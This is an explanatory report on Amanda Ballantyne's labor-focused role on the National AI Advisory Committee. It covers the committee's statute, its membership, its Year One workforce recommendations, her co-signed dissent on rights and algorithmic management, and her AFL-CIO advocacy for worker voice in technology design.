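# Amanda Ballantyne on the National AI Advisory Committee

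## The committee and Ballantyne's seat on it

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that Congress created in January 2021 to advise the President on artificial intelligence. Its first members took their seats in spring 2022. They included Amanda Ballantyne, then director of the Technology Institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of labor unions in the United States. She was the only member from a labor organization. NAIAC published most of its work as a body, so its documents seldom show what any one member wanted. Ballantyne's own positions are found in signed statements and in work done for the AFL-CIO.

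### A committee that can only advise

The committee's founding law is the National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed as one division of the annual defense authorization act. Under the section that appears in the U.S. Code as *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, the Secretary of Commerce sets up the committee and appoints its members. The committee advises the President and the National AI Initiative Office, a White House office created by the same Act to coordinate federal work on AI. Its thirteen duties cover subjects ranging from American competitiveness and the state of the science to accountability and legal rights.

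The committee must also report to the President and ten congressional committees at least once every three years. Congress wanted the first report within a year of the Act, by January 2022, but the committee had no members by then. Its Year One report came out in May 2023.

NAIAC's recommendations are not binding, and the President does not have to reply to them. The closest thing to an obligation is in the Act's rules for coordinating federal agencies, which are reproduced in full in AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), a copy in an online archive of AI laws. An interagency committee of federal officials must "take into consideration" NAIAC's recommendations, along with existing reports and the views of academic, state, industry and other groups, but officials can meet that duty by reading a recommendation and setting it aside.

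### Selection and rules of service

The Commerce Department called for nominations in September 2021 and received 487 by the October deadline, according to NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023). The law required at least nine members, and the Secretary appointed 27, for three-year terms. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that ran the committee day to day, published the names on April 14, 2022, in *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. One member, Zoë Baird of the Markle Foundation, resigned in October 2022 to take a job at Commerce, so the *Year 1 Report* lists 26.

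Members served without pay, though the statute allows travel expenses. Each candidate went through a security and conflict-of-interest review, filed a financial disclosure and certified that they were not a registered lobbyist or foreign agent. Appointees were special government employees, subject to federal ethics law. They had to stay out of deliberations and votes on any matter in which they, a close relative or their employer had a financial interest, unless an exception or a waiver applied.

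It is hard to judge how often that rule kept anyone from voting, but NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) for February 22 offer limited evidence. The committee voted that day on a proposal to make federal police agencies disclose more of the common commercial AI products they use. Ashley Llorens of Microsoft recused himself, while the members from Google, Amazon and IBM voted. The minutes give no reasons, so little can be concluded from the difference.

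Two of the rules mattered particularly for a member from a union federation. The first was that the government selected members "in their individual capacity", so the AFL-CIO had no seat of its own and Ballantyne was not its delegate. Members could also keep their seats when they changed jobs. By January 2025, Keith Strier had moved from the chipmaker NVIDIA to its rival AMD, and Trooper Sanders had left the nonprofit Benefits Data Trust, but both were still members. Ballantyne was the only member with a labor affiliation, so if she had changed jobs and stayed on, the committee could have been left with none.

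The other rule required members who mentioned NAIAC when speaking for themselves to add that the views were their own. Data & Society's *Member Perspective*, a reprint of the statement that Ballantyne and three colleagues placed at the back of the Year One report, opens with such a notice. Members could still advocate in their day jobs, and Ballantyne did. In July, the White House (2023) published an account of a listening session with union leaders that included Ballantyne among the labor participants, under the Technology Institute's name. Anything Ballantyne said there was part of the AFL-CIO's advocacy and is not evidence of NAIAC's views.

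### Ballantyne and the Technology Institute

The institute was still new when Ballantyne was appointed. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, founded it in 2021 to give working people's knowledge and interests a place in decisions about new technology, according to The School Leader's *AFL-CIO President Liz Shuler Named to TIME's Fourth Annual List*. NNCTA's biographical page, *Amanda Ballantyne*, lists the federation as having 57 unions with a total of 12.5 million workers. Ballantyne had joined the federation from the Main Street Alliance, a national network of small business owners, and had nearly twenty years of organizing, policy and legal work in unions and nonprofits, according to a biography from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

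The Commerce announcement gave each member's name and affiliation but no reasons for the choice. Ballantyne's biography in the Year One report lists her subjects as AI in hiring and performance tracking, algorithmic management, privacy, and the surveillance of workers. Algorithmic management means using software to do what a supervisor does, such as hiring, scheduling, monitoring, rating, disciplining or dismissing people. Examples include a program that ranks job applicants and one that counts warehouse workers' tasks per hour and flags those who are slow. These subjects concern how employers treat people who have jobs now, while most public discussion of AI and work is about how many jobs will disappear.

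The institute also pursued these subjects directly with the government. In 2023 the White House asked the public for information on automated surveillance and management of workers, and the institute partnered with it to brief unions on the request. Ballantyne has since left the institute. A later biography at Data & Society, a research organization, lists her as a senior fellow at the think tank New America. Smith (2026) reported in *Former NLRB Chairman Joins AFL-CIO Tech Institute* that the institute named Lauren McFerran, a former chair of the National Labor Relations Board, as its executive director in February 2026.

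### Who sat at the table

The biographies in the Year One report give an affiliation for all 26 members. Sorted by type of employer, they come out like this:

| Affiliation | Members | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, NVIDIA, Salesforce, Workday, SAS, Anthropic, DataRobot, Credo AI, Vera |
| Universities | 7 | UC San Diego, Stanford, Ohio State, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon, Rice, Brooklyn Law School |
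| Nonprofits | 5 | EqualAI, Special Competitive Studies Project, AIandYou, Data & Society, Benefits Data Trust |
| Software trade association | 1 | BSA (The Software Alliance) |
| Labor federation | 1 | AFL-CIO |

Companies and their trade association made up exactly half of the committee. The chair came from EqualAI, a nonprofit that works on bias in AI, and the vice chair came from Google.

Committee members' employers can be a misleading guide to their opinions. Liz O'Sullivan ran a company, Vera, but had earlier worked for a group that opposes surveillance technology, and she signed the four-member statement with Ballantyne. The other two signatories, Janet Haven and Frank Pasquale, came from a nonprofit and a law school. Ballantyne therefore had allies on questions of rights, but no other member had the job of speaking for workers. In the February 2024 votes, the chair polled members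 one by one and a majority decided, so a lone member could object but could not block a decision.

Officials presented the membership as a strength. NIST's appointment notice described a broad range of disciplines from academia, industry, nonprofits and civil society, and Don Graves, the Deputy Secretary of Commerce, called the members diverse. These descriptions are accurate about the sectors present but don't establish whether the proportions were right. The four signatories came closest to complaining about this from inside the committee. They wrote in the Year One report that members held a range of views on governing AI which the public deserved to see, and that American strategy should put civil and human rights ahead of corporate concerns. They objected to the committee's priorities and its openness but did not ask for different members. Christina Montgomery of IBM took a more positive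 view in the same report, writing that the text reflected "the diversity of our perspectives".

### What the statute meant for a labor member

Congress listed where members should come from: universities and similar institutions, companies in a range of industries, federal laboratories, and nonprofits and civil society groups, specifically including those working on civil rights and disability rights. The list does not include unions. The next subsection, on whose recommendations the Secretary must consider, also omits unions but includes industry and the defense and law enforcement communities.

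Union representatives could still be appointed, because a labor federation can pass as a civil society entity, and Ballantyne's appointment shows that the Secretary was willing to read the list that way. But a Secretary could also appoint nobody from a union without breaking any rule. The U.S. Department of Commerce added four members in September 2024, none of them from a union. They came from the boards or senior staff of a real estate company, a nonprofit called Heartland Forward, an arm of Arizona State University and a company called Arcadia. They were also the only members whose terms were due to run beyond April 2025, when Ballantyne's expired.

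*The FUTURE of AI Act*, from Senator Cantwell's office, summarizes a separate 2020 bill for an AI advisory committee at Commerce. The committee's 19 voting members would have had to represent a cross section including "civil liberties groups and labor organizations". The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill, according to its *Cantwell Bill Promoting Development and Understanding of Artificial Intelligence Passes Commerce Committee*. The law that established NAIAC does not include this membership requirement.

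NAIAC's workforce duty covers the use of AI for training workers, the possible consequences of "technological displacement", and training for people who face barriers to employment. One of the initiative's stated purposes is to prepare the workforce for the integration of AI. This language presents workers as people who may lose a job and need new skills. It does not mention the Technology Institute's main concerns, which were surveillance, automated discipline and workers' say in how an employer introduces a system.

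Here too, the committee could consider algorithmic management. The workforce duty introduces its examples with the word "including", so they are not a limit, and two other duties, on ethical and legal issues and on accountability and individual rights, would easily cover the topic. A labor member who wanted to raise it had to explain its relevance more fully than one who wanted to discuss training.

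### Ballantyne's assignments

The way NAIAC divided its work made that somewhat harder. In the first year it had five working groups, which gathered evidence and drafted text for the full committee, and each member joined two. Ballantyne joined the groups on the workforce and on international cooperation. NAIAC gave the workforce group the duty on training and displacement and one on regional opportunity. It gave the duties on ethics, accountability and rights to the group on trustworthy AI, chaired by Victoria Espinel, head of the software trade association. Haven and O'Sullivan were in that group but Ballantyne was not, so she had no formal part in the first drafts on the subjects where worker surveillance fitted most naturally.

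The workforce group had nine members besides the committee's chair and vice chair, who belonged to every group. Sanders led it. Four of the nine worked for companies, including Sayan Chakraborty, co-president of Workday, which sells personnel software to employers. The international group worked on aligning policy and standards with allies and lowering trade barriers. Ballantyne's contribution to its drafts is not on record.

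NAIAC rearranged its groups after the first report, and Ballantyne's position improved. NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee's web page as of that January, lists Ballantyne and Sanders as co-chairs of a group called AI in Work and the Workforce. The only other members were Fred Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University who studies workforces, and Reggie Townsend of the software company SAS. A co-chair of a group of four has far more say over the agenda than one member in nine. By February 2024, the group's plans included worker protections and a "just transition."

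### The Law Enforcement Subcommittee

Ballantyne also served on NAIAC's subcommittee on AI in law enforcement. The founding Act required NAIAC's chair to set up this subcommittee to advise on bias (including in facial recognition), data security, the adoption of AI by police, and legal standards such as privacy and civil rights. Its members did not join until April 2023. The 2025 web page lists ten, including an assistant chief of the Miami police, an executive of the data company Palantir, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union, several academics, and Ballantyne, with a term to March 2026. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) also lists her on both the committee and the subcommittee.

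Beyond the rosters, there is very little record of Ballantyne's participation. Eight of the subcommittee's ten members served on at least one of its three working groups. The other two were Ballantyne and Jane Bambauer, who chaired the subcommittee. In February 2024 the full committee voted on the subcommittee's first roadmap and on three recommendations for more openness about police use of AI, and the minutes list Ballantyne as "Not present" for all four votes. Someone at that meeting raised a labor question about what managers owe to police employees affected by AI, but the minutes do not name the speaker, and Ballantyne is not on the attendance list. NAIAC's *Law Enforcement Subcommittee Meeting Minutes* (2024) lists six members at the subcommittee's own session that April, and Ballantyne was not among them.

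*Discussing a Framework for the Responsible Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (NAIAC, 2024), a draft from that summer, names Ballantyne among the subcommittee members and credits the whole subcommittee with preparing the text. But Duke University's listing for the same paper (Bambauer, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) has seven authors and leaves out Ballantyne and two others.

Two meetings are a small sample, and people do contribute to drafts without attending meetings or being named as authors. Still, a roster alone does not justify crediting Ballantyne with the subcommittee's recommendations. Minutes from other meetings might settle the question, but NIST's *Archived Information* (2025), which lists the surviving NAIAC papers, does not include them, and anyone who wants a copy has to request it by email.

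## What the Year One report recommended on work

The Year One report, which NAIAC (2023) addressed to the President, has an eight-page chapter on work. The chapter's two objectives were to improve the government's labor market data and to train and recruit more federal staff who understand AI. Nothing in the chapter would have directly changed how a private employer uses AI on its employees, although two of the three experts on the committee's workforce panel had spoken mainly about that. The chapter is a consensus text, so it is weak evidence of what Ballantyne wanted.

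### The October 2022 panel

The panel took place on October 12, 2022, during a two-day public meeting at Stanford University. Randi Weingarten spoke as president of the American Federation of Teachers, a union. Karen Levy, a Cornell University researcher, had written a book on the surveillance of truck drivers. Daniel Chasen represented the HR Policy Association, whose members are the chief personnel officers of more than 400 large companies.

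Weingarten argued that workers should take part in decisions about AI, because otherwise it "gets done to people, not with people." Some technology helps workers do their jobs, and some takes away their skill and autonomy. Weingarten saw more examples of deskilling than of help.

Levy said that software that tracks productivity can't measure thought or attention to a customer, so employees have to concentrate on what it can count. Some systems therefore shift a burden onto workers without removing any inefficiency. In trucking, Levy reported, the drivers who objected most loudly and were most likely to quit had driven safely for decades, and they felt that the technology treated them like children. If that pattern is common, monitoring can drive away the workers employers most want to keep.

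In *Growing Opportunity for the U.S. Workforce in the Age of AI*, Chasen (2022) started from a skills shortage, citing an estimate that 2.1 million of the 4 million manufacturing jobs opening up by 2030 would go unfilled. Chasen wrote that AI could suggest training, find candidates recruiters overlook, make schedules more flexible and open jobs to disabled people. Chasen accepted that AI could also introduce bias or deny workers autonomy and dignity, but thought employers had good reason to prevent this, because a company that loses workers' trust finds it harder to hire.

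Chasen opposed uniform rules because the risks differ so much between uses such as facial recognition in job interviews and predictive text. According to the HR Policy Association, Chasen also said that guidelines should not require third-party audits, because there were no mature standards for judging whether an AI system is fair. That objection was reasonable in 2022, though standards may develop slowly if nobody has to meet them.

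The detail on Weingarten's and Levy's remarks comes from Chasen's association, the HR Policy Association, which had no reason to make their case look strong. Its shorter account, *National AI Advisory Committee Hearing on the Implications of AI* (2022), covers only Chasen. NAIAC summarized the panel in two sentences in a table at the back of the Year One report. According to that summary, the panelists discussed side effects of AI in professions such as nursing and education, and stressed that leaders should include workers' voices in deciding how to adopt technology.

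Written comments added little union perspective. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, reported that the committee received only four comments for the October meeting, and the Year One report's list of commenters includes no union.

### Who wrote the chapter

The chapter has the same title as one of the committee's working groups, "Supporting the U.S. Workforce and Providing Opportunity". Trooper Sanders led the group, and its other members were Ballantyne, Sayan Chakraborty, Christina Montgomery, Fred Oswald, Frank Pasquale, Reggie Townsend, Susan Gonzales of the nonprofit AIandYou and Haniyeh Mahmoudian of DataRobot. Of the nine, only Ballantyne and Pasquale signed the four-member statement.

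Passages in the report are hard to trace to individual members, and the working groups may also have had help with drafting. According to CAIDP, which objected to the arrangement, NIST announced in July 2022 that it would hire the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research contractor, for tasks that included drafting NAIAC's reports from members' input.

The workforce group may not have produced the whole chapter either. NAIAC had five groups but the report has four themes, and the competitiveness group has no chapter of its own. Yll Bajraktari, who led that group, had earlier been executive director of the National Security Commission on AI. Several of the chapter's proposals on federal staff come from that commission's final report.

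### Better labor market data

The data objective begins with an estimate from the consultancy McKinsey that in about 60 percent of jobs, at least a third of the work could be automated by 2030. NAIAC reasoned that people would need to know which skills were in demand near them, and that employers should hire for skills and give less weight to degrees. AI could help match workers with employers, but it would need good data to do so.

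Most of the government's data comes from the Workforce and Labor Market Information system, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics develops with state offices. It includes unemployment figures and estimates of employment and wages by occupation. Much of this data comes from surveys, which work well for the whole country but badly for small areas. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of respondents, so a region with a hundredth of the national sample has about ten times the error.

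The Arkansas Division of Workforce Services' *Workforce Data Quality and Economic Resiliency Institute* compares unemployment data to weather data. Nobody who needs a local forecast waits for a monthly national temperature, but local officials have to work from monthly national unemployment figures, and the state and local estimates derived from them are unreliable.

The figures are also almost a year old when they come out. According to the Department of Labor's *Creating a Timely, Local, and Actionable Workforce and Labor Market Information System*, the occupational estimates released in April 2024 described May 2023. If a company had replaced half of its call center staff with software in June 2023, the change could not have shown up before the 2025 release.

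NAIAC recommended that the Labor Department make real-time local data a near-term goal and keep asking for more money. The administration had sought $673.4 million for the Bureau of Labor Statistics for fiscal 2023, about 15 percent more than the previous year's $587 million. Those sums cover the entire bureau, and NAIAC gave no cost estimate for the data project. It also wanted extra money for the states' computer systems.

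The passage closest to Ballantyne's concerns is on gig workers, who take jobs one at a time, often through an app. NAIAC wanted the department to look at how this work affects their health and well-being and how vulnerable they are to harm from technology. A footnote cites a memo in which the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that enforces the right to organize, addressed unlawful electronic surveillance and automated management. Ballantyne may have written the passage, but Pasquale or another member could just as well have done so.

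On privacy, NAIAC proposed the rule that already binds the Census Bureau. Officials may use the data only for the statistical purpose for which people supplied it, and may not publish anything that identifies a person or an establishment. The rule would restrict the government but would not cover the data that employers collect on their own staff.

Unions as well as employers supported better statistics. The Workforce Information Advisory Council's *Recommendations to Improve the Workforce and Labor Market Information System* (2023) lists a member from the Washington State Labor Council, AFL-CIO, under a category for national labor federations. Unions therefore had a recognized place in the Labor Department's discussion of this data, but not on NAIAC.

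### AI skills in the federal government

The chapter's other five recommended actions are about federal staff or the supply of technical specialists. One agency had told government auditors in 2021 that it had more than 2,000 open positions requiring digital skills. NAIAC blamed low pay, a lack of training for existing staff, and slow hiring and security clearances.

The report's most ambitious proposal was a United States Digital Service Academy, an accredited university modeled on the military academies. The first class would have 500 students, who would work in government for five years in return for their education. The National Security Commission on AI had already proposed the academy, and NAIAC added courses in public administration and in the social side of technology. Existing colleges would train several times as many students on similar terms, and those graduates could also work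 for state, local or tribal governments.

For current employees, NAIAC recommended new AI career tracks, training incentives and introductory material like Finland's online course *Elements of AI*. To fill gaps sooner, it proposed strengthening programs such as the U.S. Digital Service and 18F, two in-house teams of technologists. It also suggested a reserve corps whose members would work for the government for up to 38 days a year.

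The last action was immigration reform. More than half of the American AI workforce was born abroad, as were about 66 percent of the country's AI graduates. The H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, is awarded by lottery and capped at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with graduate degrees. NAIAC asked the government to lower these barriers but did not propose a new cap.

Some of these actions could help workers outside government, since an agency can't police the use of AI without people who understand it. NAIAC listed workplace safety among the fields where agencies might employ AI ethicists and similar specialists. But the actions are mostly about how the government can find enough skilled people.

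### How much of the panel reached the text

A search of the full report, including its footnotes and appendices, finds very little on the subjects that Weingarten and Levy raised.

| Subject | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Collective bargaining | Nowhere |
| Labor unions | Ballantyne's biography; an appendix entry on the NLRB's power to investigate employers who try to prevent union membership |
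| Algorithmic management | Ballantyne's biography; the four-member statement; the title of the NLRB memo, as "automated management" |
| Workplace surveillance | Ballantyne's biography; the four-member statement; two footnotes, one citing Levy's book and one the NLRB memo |
| Workers' voice in adopting technology | Ballantyne's biography; the summary of the October panel |
| Discriminatory hiring and monitoring tools | The civil rights objective; the introduction mentions bias in hiring |

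The report's only recommendation aimed at employers' conduct concerned discriminatory tools and appeared in the chapter on trustworthy AI. NAIAC noted there that the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had warned about recruiting, hiring and monitoring software, which can illegally discriminate against disabled people. It asked for at least $4.45 million more for the Justice Department to add staff and technical expertise. It also suggested examining whether civil rights investigators needed more power to demand documents from companies.

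That could matter a great deal to a rejected applicant who can't see how a program scored people. But discrimination law protects people from worse treatment because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability. Levy's truck drivers objected to a system that demeaned experienced drivers in general, and an employer can run such a system without breaking discrimination law.

The report comes closest to Weingarten's principle in its chapter on research, where NAIAC praised research methods that give people a say in the design and use of technology meant for them. It asked the government to fund more of this work but did not ask employers to consult anyone.

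The report reflects Chasen's themes more closely. Its workforce chapter has the same emphasis on skills, job matching and candidates without traditional credentials, and the committee did not recommend the mandatory audits that Chasen opposed. But Workday's co-president was already in the working group, and Congress had described the committee's workforce duty in terms of training and displacement, so the overlap doesn't show that Chasen persuaded the members.

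### Was the focus defensible?

That duty is the best argument for the chapter, because NAIAC could say it had answered Congress's question. NAIAC also wanted a text that all 26 members, from the AFL-CIO to Amazon, could accept, and few people oppose better statistics. There is also a case for measuring first, because without local data nobody can tell where AI is displacing workers. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic wrote in the same report that "You can't manage what you can't measure". Finally, this was a first report, and NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*, from June 2023, announced new groups on work and on "Rights-Respecting AI".

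Only some of NAIAC's recommendations were things the executive branch could do at once. The Labor Department could change its own priorities, but the academy, larger budgets and higher visa caps all needed Congress. Officials were also already active on surveillance. The NLRB's general counsel had issued the memo in the footnote, and the White House requested information on the subject in 2023. A lack of executive power therefore can't explain why the committee recommended so little on surveillance.

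The criticism that the chapter treats workers mainly as people to be trained is stronger than the case for the chapter. The clearest example is the chapter's treatment of federal employees. NAIAC called the federal government the nation's largest employer and wanted it to set an example, but the chapter gives these employees and their unions no say in how agencies use AI on them. The President could have ordered agencies to consult them without waiting for better data.

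### What became of the recommendations

NIST spokesperson Rich Press said in Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023) that the President and the National AI Initiative Office would decide how to apply the recommendations.

The proposals on federal staff had the most success. In a later summary of its own impact, NAIAC listed recommendations that President Biden's 2023 AI executive order had put into practice, including recruiting and developing AI talent in government and clarifying immigration pathways for AI experts. The list does not include the digital service academy. The overlap doesn't prove that NAIAC influenced the order, since the committee had an interest in claiming influence and others had made similar proposals before it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended its instructions to agencies but did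 not automatically undo what they had already done.

NAIAC's list also omits labor market data. In June 2024, a year after the report's release, real-time data was still at the proposal stage. A presentation published by the Department of Labor suggested up to four trials in which private data companies would link their skills data to a volunteer state's wage records. It also urged the Secretary of Labor to strengthen the National Labor Exchange so that states could cheaply build real-time products on it.

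In September 2024, the Department of Labor paper still described administrative records as no timelier than before, and data on skills as scarce and usually available only at the national level. By its estimate, the May 2023 occupational figures would be nearly two years old when new ones replaced them in 2025. So NAIAC's near-term goal was unmet sixteen months after the report. These documents predate 2025, so they don't show whether the data improved in 2025 or 2026.

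## Ballantyne's case for worker rights and a labor voice

Ballantyne's clearest recorded disagreement with NAIAC is in a four-paragraph statement at the back of the Year One report. Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan and Frank Pasquale also signed it, so it shows what Ballantyne was willing to endorse but not who wrote each sentence. Only one of its sentences deals directly with algorithmic management, and none mentions unions. Ballantyne argued for unions elsewhere, on behalf of the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute.

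### What the four members asked for

Ten of the 26 members contributed to the report's pages of personal views. Six wrote alone and praised the work or looked ahead to the next report. The four-member statement was the only joint contribution and the only one that criticized the report. Its signatories welcomed many of the recommendations as answers to immediate needs, but thought that the committee should work from a strategy based on lasting values. Their requests in NAIAC's final text were these:

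| Request | Who would act | Bearing on workers |
|---|---|---|
| Base the committee's work on a framework of rights | NAIAC | Indirect |
| Pass laws on AI harms, starting with data privacy | Congress | Depends on whether the law covers employers' data |
| Create participatory audits, impact assessments and redress for harm | Not specified | Indirect |
| Convene the law enforcement subcommittee | NAIAC | None |
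| Address new protections for workers whom algorithms hire, fire, watch and manage | NAIAC | Direct |
| Investigate AI in care work, education, health care, benefits and housing | NAIAC | Partial, through care work |
| Hold much more public deliberation | NAIAC | Worker rights are among the stated aims |

The model for the first request was the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a nonbinding document that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. Its first three principles are that automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect people's data. The other two are that people should know when such a system is affecting them and be able to turn to a human when it goes wrong. The four had wanted NAIAC to build its work on a framework like this. NAIAC only referred to the Blueprint, and they called that reference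 "insufficient".

The two sides' stated principles were close. The introduction to the Year One report lists core beliefs that match the five principles almost one for one, including that people should always have a recourse such as human intervention. But these beliefs had little effect on the chapter about work, which recommended better labor statistics and more federal AI staff. Neither addresses what an employee can do when software recommends dismissal, a question NAIAC would have had to ask if it had started from the right to human recourse.

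The signatories asked for legislation because they concluded that agency actions and executive orders would not be enough, given the money, data, computing power and talent that AI companies had amassed and the evidence of harm to society. They wanted Congress to begin with "the most basic comprehensive data privacy protections", but did not specify whether these would cover the data that employers hold on their staff. Most state privacy laws protect consumers and exempt such data, and a federal law with the same exemption would not restrict workplace monitoring.

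The sentence on algorithmic management also lacks detail. The four singled out people in low-wage and precarious jobs but named no specific protection. Advance notice of monitoring, limits on what employers may record, human review of dismissals and a duty to bargain over new software would all fit the wording, and they would cost employers very different amounts. The sentence is best read as a request that NAIAC take up the subject. The nearest thing to a labor voice is the word "participatory", applied to audits, but the signatories didn't say who should participate. They asked for no union seats on NAIAC or anywhere else. A joint statement contains only what everyone will sign, so the omission is weak evidence of Ballantyne's own priorities.

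The four wanted the law enforcement subcommittee convened immediately, but this request was out of date when it appeared, since the chairs' letter at the front of the same report announced that the subcommittee's membership had recently been approved. The final text changed one phrase from the public draft, which Data & Society reprinted, so that evidence of "societal impact" became evidence of "societal impacts and harms".

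Last, they asked for public debate of the members' disagreements, which they expected to strengthen those who wanted more attention to rights. NAIAC held public sessions nearly every month in its second year, but this is weak evidence that the statement persuaded anyone. According to Government Technology's *National AI Committee*, an article on the draft report, NAIAC's chair, Miriam Vogel, was already promising more frequent meetings because AI was changing so fast. More meetings also don't necessarily make disagreements visible, and NAIAC kept issuing most of its conclusions by consensus.

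### Where the industry members differed

Members from industry did not argue against regulation. Sayan Chakraborty of the personnel software company Workday wrote that AI could help workers and employers adapt to economic change, but could also cause unintended harm. Chakraborty wanted "balanced frameworks and regulatory approaches" that built trust while leaving room for innovation, and thought policy had to keep pace with the technology. Paula Goldman of Salesforce called for guardrails on generative AI and named the workplace as one of the areas at stake. Christina Montgomery wrote that IBM had advocated rules based on risk, and that companies should sometimes ask whether to build a system at all.

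Victoria Espinel, head of the software trade association BSA, most emphasized the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released in January 2023 as a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and reducing the risks of an AI system. She wanted pilot programs in government and wider use by companies. She reasoned that AI products will succeed only if the public trusts them, which gives companies a commercial reason to make them trustworthy.

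The four signatories disagreed with their colleagues about who should make the decision when a useful system harms people, though they did not reject the framework. If a warehouse used software to set the pace of work and that pace caused injuries, a company following NIST's framework would identify the risk, measure it and try to reduce it, but would also judge how much risk was acceptable. The signatories wanted civil and human rights to take priority over "corporate concerns", and they wanted public-interest audits through which an injured worker might get redress. Chakraborty's "balanced" approach would settle conflicts between the two case by case.

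There is a good argument for the voluntary approach. The framework already existed, companies could use it immediately, and a declaration of rights doesn't give engineers a method for testing systems. Public-interest audits would also suffer from the lack of mature standards for judging whether a system is fair, a problem Daniel Chasen had raised at the October 2022 panel.

But Espinel's point about trust is weaker at work. A consumer who distrusts an app can often delete it, but employers buy monitoring software, and the workers it monitors usually can't refuse it without quitting. A vendor can therefore do well with a product that workers distrust, as long as managers like it. The four did not make this argument, but it is probably the best reason to think workers need something firmer than a voluntary framework.

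When other members discussed workers, they tended to focus on job losses and lack of knowledge about AI. At a Brookings Institution panel on the draft report, Reggie Townsend of SAS said "there will be displacement", but argued that deliberate choices could make AI support more workers than it replaced. Townsend and Susan Gonzales of AIandYou called for public awareness campaigns. These could help people who don't know that software is used to evaluate them, but knowing how software counts tasks doesn't give a warehouse worker any say in how it does so.

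In October 2023, NAIAC brought the two approaches closer together by recommending that federal agencies use the NIST framework in a way that respected rights. It said agencies should define algorithmic discrimination within their own fields, develop the technical skill to enforce the law, and make sure that AI could not be used to violate civil rights. This moved the committee's consensus toward the four-member statement on discrimination, but NAIAC's summary of the recommendation did not mention workplace surveillance or unions.

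### The argument Ballantyne made for the Technology Institute

Ballantyne also took the labor case to Congress. In fall 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held closed-door "AI Insight Forums", and the one on innovation met on October 24 (Forlizzi, *Statement to the US Senate*, 2023). *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Schumer's office, lists Ballantyne as a participant from the Technology Institute. Turkopticon, a group that organizes workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, cited an Axios report that the forum had 12 industry executives and one labor leader.

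The following year Ballantyne published a detailed version of the institute's argument with Jodi Forlizzi, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist and adviser to the institute who had also attended the forum, and Crystal Weise, who worked on innovation policy at the institute. The article identifies Ballantyne by her posts at the AFL-CIO and does not mention NAIAC. The federation endorsed the article's ideas in a reply, part of Issues in Science and Technology's *Workers and Technology*. The article is therefore good evidence of what Ballantyne argued for the labor movement, but it does not show what the committee thought.

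In *A Vision for Centering Workers in Technology Development*, Ballantyne, Forlizzi and Weise (2024) began their case with public research funding. The federal government spent an estimated $200 billion on research and development in 2022, including $1.75 billion on AI outside defense. Workers help pay for this research as taxpayers and later have to use the results, but they seldom help decide what researchers build. Ballantyne and her coauthors wanted researchers to consult workers through their unions while still designing a technology.

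Their main reason was that workers know things about a job that its designers don't. The best example comes from an ongoing study in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and other universities worked with the union UNITE HERE on software that assigns rooms to hotel housekeepers. The software ranked rooms by guest priority but didn't account for the distance between rooms or the effort each cleaning task required. Housekeepers often push a 200-pound cart through very large buildings, so an order that looked efficient on a screen could slow them down. They also lost the freedom to plan a better route. In design sessions, housekeepers suggested better ways to communicate with supervisors and features to stop managers from assigning too many rooms.

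This is persuasive because the fault is easy to check. Software that leaves out walking distance will sometimes send people on wasteful routes, and the people pushing the carts will notice first. But the article gives no figure for the time lost, so it's unclear how much a hotel would gain from consulting its workers.

The other main example is bus driving. Between 2021 and 2023, drivers in the United States and Canada described their work to researchers in a project involving Carnegie Mellon, the Technology Institute and two transit unions. Drivers cope with snow, floods, construction and lost GPS signals, and they help passengers in medical emergencies, give directions and assist people with disabilities. A white paper from the project concluded that automated vehicles could not fill all these roles, even if they could drive.

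The unions had an obvious interest in the answer. The list of tasks is still useful, whoever paid for it, because a transit agency that automated only the driving would need another way to help a passenger in a wheelchair. But this doesn't show that the person who helps must also be the driver. The authors also argued that transport workers could have warned against robotaxis that later blocked emergency crews and, in one case, dragged a pedestrian. They may be right, but a few incidents can't show how robotaxis compare with human drivers overall.

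Ballantyne and colleagues used history to argue that workers need not lose their jobs to automation. In the 1940s, telephone operators wrote out billing records by hand. When companies later switched to automatic billing with punch cards, unions and employers trained the operators to run the new machines. The training protected operators from a change in one of their tasks, but it could not preserve the occupation, and automatic switching eventually eliminated most of their jobs.

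### What unions would add

An employer could accept everything about the hotel software and still see no need for a union, because it could survey the housekeepers or hire one to advise the developers. Part of the article's answer is a "voice gap", meaning that most workers have less say over new technology than they want. A further difficulty, which the article does not spell out, is that a worker who explains exactly how a job is done may be helping a company to automate it, and one who complains alone may fear the consequences. A union can negotiate over what happens to the information and to the jobs.

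That makes bargaining power as important to the case as knowledge, and Ballantyne and colleagues asked for both. They wanted the government to require research grantees to partner with labor and to let grants pay for the staff and systems these partnerships need. They also asked Congress for laws to protect and expand collective bargaining. Neither the Year One recommendations nor the four-member statement had gone that far.

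Some of this was already under way. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 required the National Science Foundation (NSF) to bring workers' perspectives into its programs through partnerships with labor organizations. In September 2024, the NSF signed a memorandum with the AFL-CIO and the Technology Institute on sharing information and coordinating programs. A separate $504 million program for regional technology hubs required the involvement of labor or workforce training organizations, so a hub could meet the requirement with only a training provider, which doesn't represent employees. The AFL-CIO and Microsoft agreed in 2023 to bring workers' views into AI development and to respect employees' right to unionize.

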